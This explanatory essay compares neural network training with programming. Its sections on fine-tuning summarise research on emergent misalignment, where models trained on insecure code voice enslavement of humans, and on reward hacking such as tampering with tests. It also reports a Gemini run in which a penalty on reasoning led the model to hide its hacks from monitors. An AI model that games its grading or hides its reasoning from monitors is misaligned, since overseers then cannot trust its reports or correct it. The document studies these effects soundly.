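# How neural network training differs from programming, and where meta-learning and architecture search blur the line

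## What is a program, and what is a trained neural network?

A computer program is a set of instructions that someone writes and a machine carries out. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers rarely choose these numbers by hand. Instead, they train the network by running software that feeds it examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the error.

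Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained networks, and so are most systems that recognise faces or translate text. They run on ordinary computers, inside ordinary software, but their behaviour comes mostly from training. People wrote the software that does the training, whereas the programmers of a spreadsheet write the instructions for its behaviour directly.

### Instructions and weights

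US copyright law, quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Program that may include a videogame*, defines a program as statements or instructions that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to "bring about a certain result". The definition doesn't mention programming languages, but the rules of a program's language fix what each instruction does. For some languages, researchers have written those rules as mathematics, called a formal semantics. *Context and motivations*, from the developers of CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into code a processor can run, describes a formal semantics as a mathematical relation between programs and their possible behaviours. The rules therefore determine what a program should do on a given input before anyone runs it.

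To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, a programmer writes down a rule they already know: multiply by 1.8, then add 32. The program works even for temperatures nobody has tried, because the rule covers them.

The usual notation for a network is f(x; θ). Here x is the input, θ (theta) is the whole list of weights, and f is the architecture, the fixed arrangement of operations that says how inputs and weights combine into an output. A very small stand-in for a network could have just two weights:

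f(x; θ) = θ₁x + θ₂

Before training, the weights are random. If they start at 0.3 and −4, the function turns 100 °C into 26 °F. To train it, an engineer supplies data, such as the pairs 0 → 32 and 100 → 212, and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, such as the average squared error. For each weight, the training code calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This move is called a gradient step, and repeating the process many times is called gradient descent. After enough steps, the weights are very close to 1.8 and 32, without anyone having typed in those values.

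Real networks stack many layers of multiplication and addition with a simple non-linear operation between them, and large ones have hundreds of billions of weights. In a language model, x is the text so far, and the output is a probability for each possible next piece. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the piece that came next.

Microgpt, a tiny language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026, shows what the loss measures. It learns from a list of 32,000 names to produce names one character at a time. According to Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), its loss falls from about 3.3 to 2.37 over 1,000 steps. The starting value matches guessing uniformly at random, because there are 27 symbols (the letters and a marker for where a name begins or ends) and the natural logarithm of 27 is about 3.3. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to giving the right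 character a probability of roughly 1 in 11, so the model has learned something about names, though it is still wrong most of the time.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Using the network means computing f(x; θ) for new inputs, without computing a loss or updating the weights. When someone chats with a language model, the conversation changes x but not θ.

### Four things that people call "the AI"

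A good deal of confusion comes from using one word for four separate artefacts.

| Artefact | What it contains | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | The operations that combine inputs and weights | Programmers write it |
| Training code | The software that feeds in data, measures the loss and updates the weights | Programmers write it |
| Data and loss | The examples, and the measure of error | People collect, write or label the examples, and choose the measure |
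| Weights | The numbers in θ | The training code computes them from the data, usually from a random start |

Microgpt is small enough that a reader can see all four at once. Karpathy's *microgpt* describes a single file of 200 lines of Python that contains the dataset handling, the architecture, the optimizer (the part that calculates how far to move each weight), the training loop and the loop for generating new names. The trained model has 4,192 weights, according to *microgpt demystifying llms*. None of their final values are written in the file, because they are produced only when it runs.

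The four can also be released separately. Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that "open" models are open to different degrees: some developers release only the weights, some also release the data, and some release the training code as well. People with the weights and the architecture can use a model without seeing its training data.

Keeping the artefacts apart also helps with the question of whether experts understand AI. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the claim that scientists must understand AI because they built it. They argue that the readable code is the machinery that adjusts the numbers, not the AI itself. An engineer can know the training code very well without having looked at any of the weights in months. This seems right, although the architecture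 code also runs whenever anyone uses the model, so part of the finished system is readable, but that part doesn't determine much about what the system will do.

### Training as a compiler

The best-known attempt to describe all this in programming terms is Karpathy's late-2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Karpathy was then head of AI at Tesla, as Boykis noted in a response, *Data ex machina* (2017). He called hand-written code Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, the program is the weights, and "no human is involved in writing this code" because there are millions of weights. People specify a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go. They write an architecture, which defines a region of possible programs, and have a computer search that region for one that works.

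Karpathy compared training to compiling. In ordinary software, a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that a machine runs. In what he calls Software 2.0, the source code is the dataset and the architecture, and training compiles them into a binary, the trained network.

This is a good description of how people work. When a network fails on some rare kind of image, engineers typically add labelled examples of that kind and retrain, much as a programmer edits the source and recompiles. Karpathy expected teams to split into people who edit datasets and a smaller group who maintain the training code. He also saw that software built this way could fail silently, for instance by absorbing biases in its data.

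The word "compiler" is the problem, because a compiler has to preserve a meaning that the source code already has. CompCert's developers have proved for most of their compiler that if it produces machine code without reporting an error, that code's observable behaviour is always something the source program allowed. The Copyright Office makes a similar assumption when it treats source code and compiled code as two representations of one program. Compilers do have bugs, and Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown ones, but these count as bugs only because the language already defined the correct behaviour.

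A dataset settles no such thing for inputs outside it. Go back to the temperature converter and give it a third weight:

f(x; θ) = θ₁x + θ₂ + θ₃x²

If it is trained on the same two pairs, the weights (1.8, 32, 0) and (0.8, 32, 0.01) both fit perfectly, with a loss of zero. At 50 °C, the first set gives the correct answer, 122 °F, while the second gives 97 °F. Nothing in the data favours either set, so which one training comes closer to depends on where the weights started and how the training code moves them. A third example at 50 °C would leave only the first set, but a network with billions of weights that takes in any sentence has far more ways to fit its training examples and still give different answers to other inputs.

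Programming languages and datasets both leave some behaviour open, but a dataset leaves far more. C does not fully fix the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, and a compiler may pick any permitted order. One could defend the analogy by calling a dataset a very loose specification, with training picking one of the behaviours it allows. However, the C standard lists the permitted behaviours, while a dataset permits any output for an unseen input. A compiler can also reject a program that makes no sense, whereas training code still produces weights from contradictory labels.

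Trained networks often do very well on new inputs. Engineers find out whether a particular network does by testing it on examples they held back from training, because they can't derive this from what the dataset means.

Karpathy has since moved the emphasis from datasets to goals. In a November 2025 restatement that Willison (2025) reproduces, he describes specifying an objective and searching for a network that does well on it. He says the best predictor of success is whether a task is verifiable, meaning that a system can attempt it repeatedly and efficiently, and an automatic process can score each attempt. This explains better than the compiler analogy why training works in some areas and not in others. The same gap remains, though, because a network's score on its training attempts does not determine what the network does elsewhere.

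### Short recipes, long results

The code that defines and trains a network can be very short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. A full chatbot takes more code, but not that much more. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes Karpathy's project of that name, which covers training, use and a web interface in about 8,000 lines. Using it to train a model that can hold a conversation costs about $100 in rented computing.

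Lillicrap and Kording were interested in whether a short description of the result exists at all. The number of lines is not really the point, since many ordinary programs have millions. Tic-tac-toe has a short description. There are 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. Nor had anyone found a short description for networks that classify everyday photographs. At the time, researchers could not readily shrink these networks below about 100,000 weights, and people could not understand even the shrunken versions.

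Their explanation is that most of the information comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short formula generates facts like these. The recipe can be short because the data supplies them. So people understand the recipe, but that doesn't give them an understanding of the result. Researchers have since learned to identify some of what the weights encode, though far from all of it.

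Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming?*, reached a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. He borrowed the physicist Percy Bridgman's principle that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations people perform with it, and asked what people do with programs. He found almost no difference between running a program and running a trained network, since in both cases a machine follows instructions step by step. The two are plainly constructed differently, since people write programs but train networks.

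Understanding and verification are the harder cases. To understand a program, a person can read the code or ask whoever wrote it. This is more difficult with large programs, and Petricek admitted that a huge simulation may be too much for any one reader to understand. But someone knows, or at least once knew, why each line is there. To explain one weight like this, a person would have to go back through the entire training run. To verify a program, a programmer can state what it should do and prove, perhaps very laboriously, that it does it. With a network, people can prove that the arithmetic runs correctly, but it is harder to prove that the network recognises cats, partly because nobody has a precise statement of what a cat looks like. People often train a network because they can't write the specification, so they have no specification to check it against.

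### Grown, not made?

Many people in the field sum up these differences by saying that AI systems are grown. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credits the phrase to his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, Amodei writes, because a human programmed it to. Nobody can say precisely why a language model picks one word over another in a summary. Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener provides water, sunlight and a trellis, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from those conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their chapter on this subject "Grown, Not Crafted".

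Trott has mixed feelings about the phrase. It quickly conveys that people can create something without fully understanding it, but it doesn't specify what they don't understand, and he thinks plain words do better. Engineers know that a language model learned to predict text, and they know the procedure by which it learned. They often don't know why it also became able to do other things, or how particular weights produce particular behaviour.

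The word "grown" may also make developers sound more passive than they are. They make three of the four artefacts, and they can do so with a definite result in mind. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and they write in the preface that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what Claude does. Gardening has no equivalent. They also warn in the preface, which Currier (2026) reproduces in *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026*, that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect these ideals. Such a mismatch would be a bug in a compiler, but it is an expected hazard of training.

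Breeding may be a closer comparison for training than gardening. Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, counts domesticated plants and animals as technology because humans shaped them to suit human needs, and contrasts them with cars, where an engineer could explain what every part is for. A breeder repeatedly selects for a purpose without designing the horse's muscles. Similarly, developers steer training toward a goal without fully understanding the network it produces. But the comparison explains little about how training works, and it fits the weights much better than the code around them.

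Processes that alter an AI system can be compared by what changes, what determines the change, and what stays fixed. When a programmer repairs the temperature converter, the instructions change, the programmer's reasoning determines how, and the meaning of the language stays fixed. When the training code adjusts a network, the weights change. The training code computes the change from the data, the loss and the current weights, and the architecture normally stays fixed. When a user prompts a chatbot, the user changes the input x, which can greatly change what the model does, while the architecture and the weights stay fixed. In a 2025 talk that Trencseni (2025) summarises, Karpathy called this Software 3.0, with the English prompt as the new source code.

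## How does a training step differ from a programmer's edit?

Suppose a function should triple its input but returns it unchanged. A programmer fixes the function by changing `return x` to `return 3*x`. The edit changes one line, the new rule covers every number, and anyone who reads the line can see what it does.

Now suppose the faulty part is a network with two weights:

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)

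ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a non-linear operation that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If both weights are 1, the network returns any positive input unchanged, like the faulty program. But the training code receives an example, such as the input 2 with the target output 6, rather than the rule "triple the input".

### One step by hand

The network first computes its output for the example. Multiplying 2 by w₁ gives 2, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and multiplying by w₂ gives 2 again. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals ½ × (2 − 6)² = 8.

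The training code then finds the gradient, or slope of the loss, for each weight by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the network, multiplying the effects along the way:

- **Output:** the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 − 6 = −4, so raising the output slightly lowers the loss by four times as much.
- **w₂:** this weight multiplies the number 2, so a small rise in w₂ raises the output by twice as much. Its gradient is −4 × 2 = −8.
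- **w₁:** a small rise in w₁ passes through the input (2), ReLU (a slope of 1, because the number is positive) and w₂ (1). Its gradient is −4 × 1 × 1 × 2 = −8.

To lower the loss, the training code moves each weight against its gradient, multiplied by a step size that an engineer has chosen. With a step size of 0.05, both weights rise by 0.4, to 1.4. The output becomes 1.4 × 1.4 × 2 = 3.92, which is closer to 6 but still wrong. Repeating the step on the same example gives:

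| Steps taken | Each weight | Output for 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.92 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.691 | 5.72 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.739 | 6.04 | 0.001 |

Backpropagation matters because it computes the gradient efficiently. It gets the slope for every weight from one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network would also find the gradient, but a network with billions of weights would need billions of runs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986, and training code still relies on it. In practice, the code averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and the optimizer usually adjusts the step size for each weight.

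The gradient is only a local slope, though. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.05, both weights would jump to 5 and the output to 50. The next step would overcorrect and send both weights to −215. Then w₁ times 2 would be negative, so ReLU would turn it into zero and the output would be zero. Both gradients would also be zero, so more training on this example would never change the weights. The engineer's choice of step size alone would cause this failure, since the rule, the example and the architecture are the same as before.

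### What the example leaves open

Neither of the two weights was really wrong, since setting either one to 3 and leaving the other alone would have worked. The training code changed both because both could raise the output, and in a large network it typically changes a vast number of weights at once. Someone can point to the line that does the tripling after the programmer's edit, whereas after training the tripling is a property of the two weights together.

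Any two positive weights with a product of 3, such as 1 and 3 or 30 and 0.1, triple every positive number. Training from (1, 1) ends near (1.73, 1.73). A network that starts at (0.5, 2) initially gives the same outputs as one that starts at (1, 1), but small steps on the same example take it to about (1.29, 2.33). As with the three-weight temperature converter, the final weights depend on where training began, but here all these pairs give the same outputs.

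The step also changed the network's answers for numbers other than 2. For an input of 1,000, the output rose from 1,000 to 1,960, although nobody had trained the network on 1,000. People want this effect from training and call it generalisation. But if only the answer for 2 had been supposed to change, the same step would have made the other answers wrong. A programmer can change that one answer by writing `if x == 2: return 6`, but a training example doesn't specify which other answers should stay the same. Its effect on them depends on the architecture, the current weights and the training code.

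The training step did not change the network's output for negative inputs. For an input of −1, the network returns 0 both before and after the step, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The program with `return 3*x` correctly returns −3.

Adding the example −1 → −3 doesn't help. The network outputs 0 and the loss is 4.5, yet both gradients are zero. A small change to w₂ has no effect because w₂ multiplies zero, and a small change to w₁ has no effect because ReLU still outputs zero. Making w₁ negative by hand would let the network handle negative inputs, but it would then return 0 for positive ones, so no pair of weights can triple both.

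The architecture has to change. With a second unit, the network becomes

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x) + w₄ · ReLU(w₃ · x)

and the weights 1, 3, −1 and −3 (w₁ to w₄) triple every number. If w₃ and w₄ start at −1, training on the new example works, and the first step moves the output for −1 from −1 to −1.21. If w₃ starts at +1 instead, the second unit is as blocked as the first, and training is stuck again. Someone has to add the unit, or write a program that searches for architectures, because gradient steps on the weights never will.

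### Same data, different networks

Large networks that fit the same data can perform differently on unfamiliar data, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained image classifiers several times with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, the number from which the code derives its random choices. The resulting networks scored almost identically on held-out images like those in the training data, but their scores varied much more on pixelated or otherwise degraded images. Networks that detect eye disease showed the same pattern on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

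Neural network training is underspecified, meaning that the data, the loss and the usual test don't determine which of many equally good networks it will produce. Two programmers can also write different programs that pass the same tests, but they can read each other's code to find an input on which the programs disagree. Engineers comparing two trained networks mostly have to guess what kind of input might produce different outputs, then test it.

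### Learning one thing and losing another

Further training can also undo what a network already knows. This happens even when the network has room for both things, as the two-weight function from the temperature converter shows:

f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂

If both weights start at zero and the function is trained on 1 → 3, the weights end at 1.5 and 1.5, which gives the right answer. If it is then trained only on 2 → 6, the gradient for θ₁ is twice that for θ₂, because θ₁ multiplies the input, and the weights end at 2.1 and 1.8. The function now correctly returns 6 for 2, but it returns 3.9 for 1 instead of 3. Weights of 3 and 0 would have fit both examples, and training on the two together would have found them. Training on the second alone couldn't, because its loss didn't depend on the first.

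McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single digits, then trained it to add two, and the network soon lost its ability to add one. The usual precautions are to mix old examples in with the new ones, take smaller steps, or keep some weights fixed. A programmer who writes a function for adding two normally doesn't have to do anything to protect the function for adding one.

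With language models, the problem arises mainly in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Companies routinely fine-tune models, for instance for legal or medical work. This can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a finding by Rim and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%, and their own models also became somewhat worse after training on secure code.

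### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can also add behaviour that nobody put in the data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security vulnerability, without comment or warning. GPT-4o had rarely written insecure code before, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

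The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed. It sometimes stated that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, or gave harmful advice in response to innocent questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers didn't intend, while the original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment and describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

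The 20% probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the eight questions were selected after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Still, 6% is a lot for a model that had only learned to write bad code.

The controls suggest that fine-tuning in general didn't cause the effect. Models trained on secure code didn't show it. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't show it either when the researchers rewrote the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example for teaching. Only the context of the code had changed, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the intention implied by the answers matters more than their content.

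A programmer can review an edit before accepting it, but a similar review of training data can miss harmful effects. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues used 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o had generated under an instruction to be evil. They removed the instruction and trained a model on the numbers, and it too gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had a similar format. These sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, which might have made a careful reviewer suspicious. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment that filtered such numbers out. The sequences came from a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through insecure code, and training on them could still cause misalignment. This kind of transmission depends on the model that generates the data and the model trained on it having the same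 or closely matched starting weights. A reviewer could therefore read every line of the dataset and find nothing wrong, because its effect depends on the weights it will change.

### Why the change spreads

Researchers still disagree about two main explanations. One is that the model already contains something like a set of characters, learned from human writing, and that fine-tuning strengthens a bad one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns, or features, associated with misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly.

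In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation by adjusting features directly. Strengthening individual features in normal models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

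Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of an evil persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern did not appear when they instructed a model to play an evil character. When they rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing its content, the effect fell by about half on average.

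These findings seem more compatible than the dispute suggests. Features could explain what kind of behaviour appears, and distance could explain where it appears. But Li and colleagues also found evidence against a single shared mechanism. When they took the internal "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse. Their scores came from another language model and correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.6), so the exact strength of the relationship is uncertain.

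The effect may also be unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in the length of the responses. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Schreiber and Goldstein tried 12 open models with two random seeds each, and only two models showed the effect with both seeds. Three others, including the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, showed it with only one. This is another case of underspecification, in which the random seed affects whether a model gives violent answers to ordinary questions.

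Some changes also spread further than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts a follow-up experiment in which researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds. The model then began to answer other questions like someone from the 19th century, including questions about the place of women.

The same essay describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 with a different result. The company trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated a great deal on graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt stated that it would be graded and a grader was visible. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which learning to cheat on coding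 tasks led to much broader misalignment. Nobody can yet reliably predict which of these outcomes a particular dataset will produce.

### Repairing it with more training

A programmer can remove an edit that causes trouble, but researchers dealing with emergent misalignment have mostly tried to change the training process or train the model further.

One idea for preventing this misalignment is to stop training early. Betley and colleagues doubted that this would work, because in the model they followed, the ability to write insecure code was still improving when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein got better results with a wider range of models. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the coding skill. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they couldn't access, taking much smaller training steps removed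 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

But when they trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, stopping early never avoided the misalignment without losing too much of the skill. Their test questions were about safety and harm, as was the medical advice, so the wanted and unwanted changes may have been too close to separate, which fits the results about distance. Early stopping is worth trying, but it depends on the side effect appearing later than the skill, which doesn't always happen.

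Another idea is to train the model on good examples afterwards so that it forgets the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that such repairs can be incomplete. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

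Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when the prompt included a coding template. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. It answered ordinary questions normally, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

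In a program, this condition would be an `if` statement that checks for fish, and somebody could search the code for it. In the network, it exists only in the combined effect of the weights. The researchers found it because they had made the dataset and knew where to look.

### Penalties and prohibitions

So far the unwanted behaviour has been a side effect. Training can also target such behaviour directly by scoring it badly whenever it occurs, which might give developers more control. Developers do this in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the training code makes highly scored attempts more likely. Models trained this way often learn reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the code.

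In October 2026, Google described what happened when a penalty for such shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on its new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During that run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

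The number of hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, if the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to how many hacks there were. The penalty on the reasoning probably caused this, because in a comparable run without it, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This was one small run, but OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had similarly reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made it harder to see.

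In the tripling example, the loss specified an output, and training could reach it through any pair of weights that produced it. Similarly, the penalty here lowered the score for reasoning that discussed a hack, and the model could avoid it by hacking less or by writing about its hacks less. Hacking less also means giving up any reward the hacks earned, so training can favour leaving the hacks out of the reasoning even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

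A programmer who wants to forbid tampering with tests can make the test files read-only. The operating system then blocks every attempt to change them, whatever the model writes in its reasoning, unless the restriction has a flaw. Penalising tampering during training only makes it less likely, by an amount that depends on how often it comes up and how reliably the grader detects it.

One weakness of prohibitions is that someone has to define exactly what they cover. A filter that deletes the word "hack" will reliably remove the word but won't prevent hacking. No file permission can stop a model from misleading the user, so developers have to rely on training for that. *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage from Google's report saying that the company now avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Google would rather have that reasoning reveal bad behaviour than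 merely look good.

### Doesn't ordinary software break like this too?

A programmer's edit can also have unintended effects, so people who have maintained large programs may think the contrast with training flatters programmers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks put the chance that fixing one defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent. Old programs can have so many hidden dependencies that programmers are afraid to change certain parts. In July 2024, a faulty configuration file for CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the update contained no new program code.

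One could even say that emergent misalignment is an ordinary software problem. If persona features explain it, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a component that many other behaviours also use. Programmers face the same problem when they change a shared function for one feature and break others that depend on it.

I think this objection is right about how often things go wrong, but programming errors are easier to trace and anticipate. Less than three weeks after the crash, CrowdStrike's engineers reported that it happened because one part of the software expected 21 values and another supplied 20. Betley and colleagues first released their finding in February 2025, and researchers were still disputing its cause in August 2026. Before changing a shared function, a programmer can usually list the places that call it. The nearest equivalent for fine-tuning is a statistical prediction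 like the one Li and colleagues made, which is useful but only identifies which prompts are more likely to go wrong.

A training step is also harder to undo than a programmer's edit. Programmers can often remove one old edit and keep everything that came later. Subtracting an old training step from the final weights doesn't remove its full effect, because each later step depended on the weights that the earlier ones had left behind. In the tripling example, the first of the three steps added 0.4 to each weight. Subtracting 0.4 from each final weight lowers the output for 2 to about 3.58. If the first step had never happened, and training had consisted of only two steps, the output would be 5.72. Engineers can go back to a saved copy of the weights, but then they lose all the training since.

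Engineers can limit the damage in other ways. Schreiber and Goldstein used a common method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Deleting the added weights restores the original model exactly, like reverting an edit, but it also removes the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. To keep that skill and remove only the violent answers, engineers would have to find out which parts of the added weights produce which behaviour. Researchers have some methods for targeted edits to weights, but the added weights aren't divided into one set for code and another for violence.

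## Can weights hold any program, and does training find it?

A network with two ReLU units can triple every number, positive or negative, but training never finds the right weights if the second unit starts out blocked. This is the difference between expressivity, what an architecture could compute with some setting of its weights, and learnability, what a given training procedure finds in practice. Mathematicians have proved strong theorems about expressivity, but none of them shows that training will find the weights.

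### The universality theorems

The best-known result is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in several versions from 1989 onwards. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any chosen margin of error, some network with enough units in a single layer between input and output stays within that margin over the whole range.

For example, each ReLU unit can add one bend to the network's graph, so ten units can approximate a curve with ten straight pieces. For the function x² between 0 and 1, ten equal pieces keep the error to at most 0.0025, and twenty pieces cut it to about 0.0006. But the theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen range. The last piece continues in a straight line, so the ten-piece network returns 18.1 for an input of 10, while the program `x*x` returns 100.

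The number of units is also a problem. Ten pieces per input means a hundred cells for two inputs and a thousand for three. Zach Furman's LessWrong essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) explains that this exponential growth is unavoidable for arbitrary functions, and that a network for one-megapixel images would need more units than there are atoms in the universe. Such a network would essentially be a lookup table. Real image classifiers work with millions of weights, so the functions they learn must be far from arbitrary.

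A program can also run for as long as it needs to, whereas a fixed stack of layers always performs the same number of steps. Recurrent networks feed their own state back in at every step. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network, with fractions as its weights, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A single network of 886 units is enough to run any program.

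Their construction keeps a whole memory in the digits of one number. Suppose the memory is a stack of bits, where only the top bit is accessible, and an empty stack is 0. The network then needs three operations:

- **Add a bit:** divide the number by 4, then add 0.75 for a 1 or 0.25 for a 0. Adding a 1 and then a 0 gives 0.75 and then 0.4375.
- **Read the top bit:** multiply by 4, subtract 2, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. For 0.4375 this correctly gives 0.
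- **Remove the top bit:** multiply by 4, then subtract 3 if the bit was a 1 or 1 if it was a 0. Here this brings back 0.75.

Units that multiply, add and clip can do all of this, and two stacks can represent a Turing machine's entire memory. But every stored bit takes two more binary digits of precision, so a standard 64-bit number runs out of room after about 26 bits. Real computers have finite memory too, but their owners can add more without rewriting the program, whereas a recurrent network with a fixed number of units and fixed precision has a fixed memory limit, however long it runs.

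Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, and its attention mechanism lets each position use information from other positions. In the proof, the transformer produces one output for each step of the Turing machine and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at the current place in its memory. The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, attention that picks out the best match exactly, and as many output steps as the machine needs.

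The number of steps a transformer can take strongly affects which problems it can solve. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later showed that, with more realistic precision, a transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. If it can first write intermediate tokens, up to a number that grows polynomially with the input length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

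### Compiling a program into weights

All these proofs work by construction, meaning that someone writes down suitable weights without training. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, does this automatically. It translates a program into a transformer's weights instead of machine code.

The source language is a version of RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021 so that each operation would correspond to a part of a transformer. This three-line program works out, at each position in a text, what share of the letters so far are x:

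```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
share = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", it should produce the following values:

| Position | Letter | `is_x` | Positions that `prevs` selects | `share` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 |

A transformer stores a list of numbers for each position. Tracr gives every possible letter, every possible position and every variable in the program its own slots in that list. It compiles the program's first line into part of a layer that processes each position separately. Roughly, the weight from the slot for the letter x to the slot for `is_x` is 1, and the weights from the other letters are 0.

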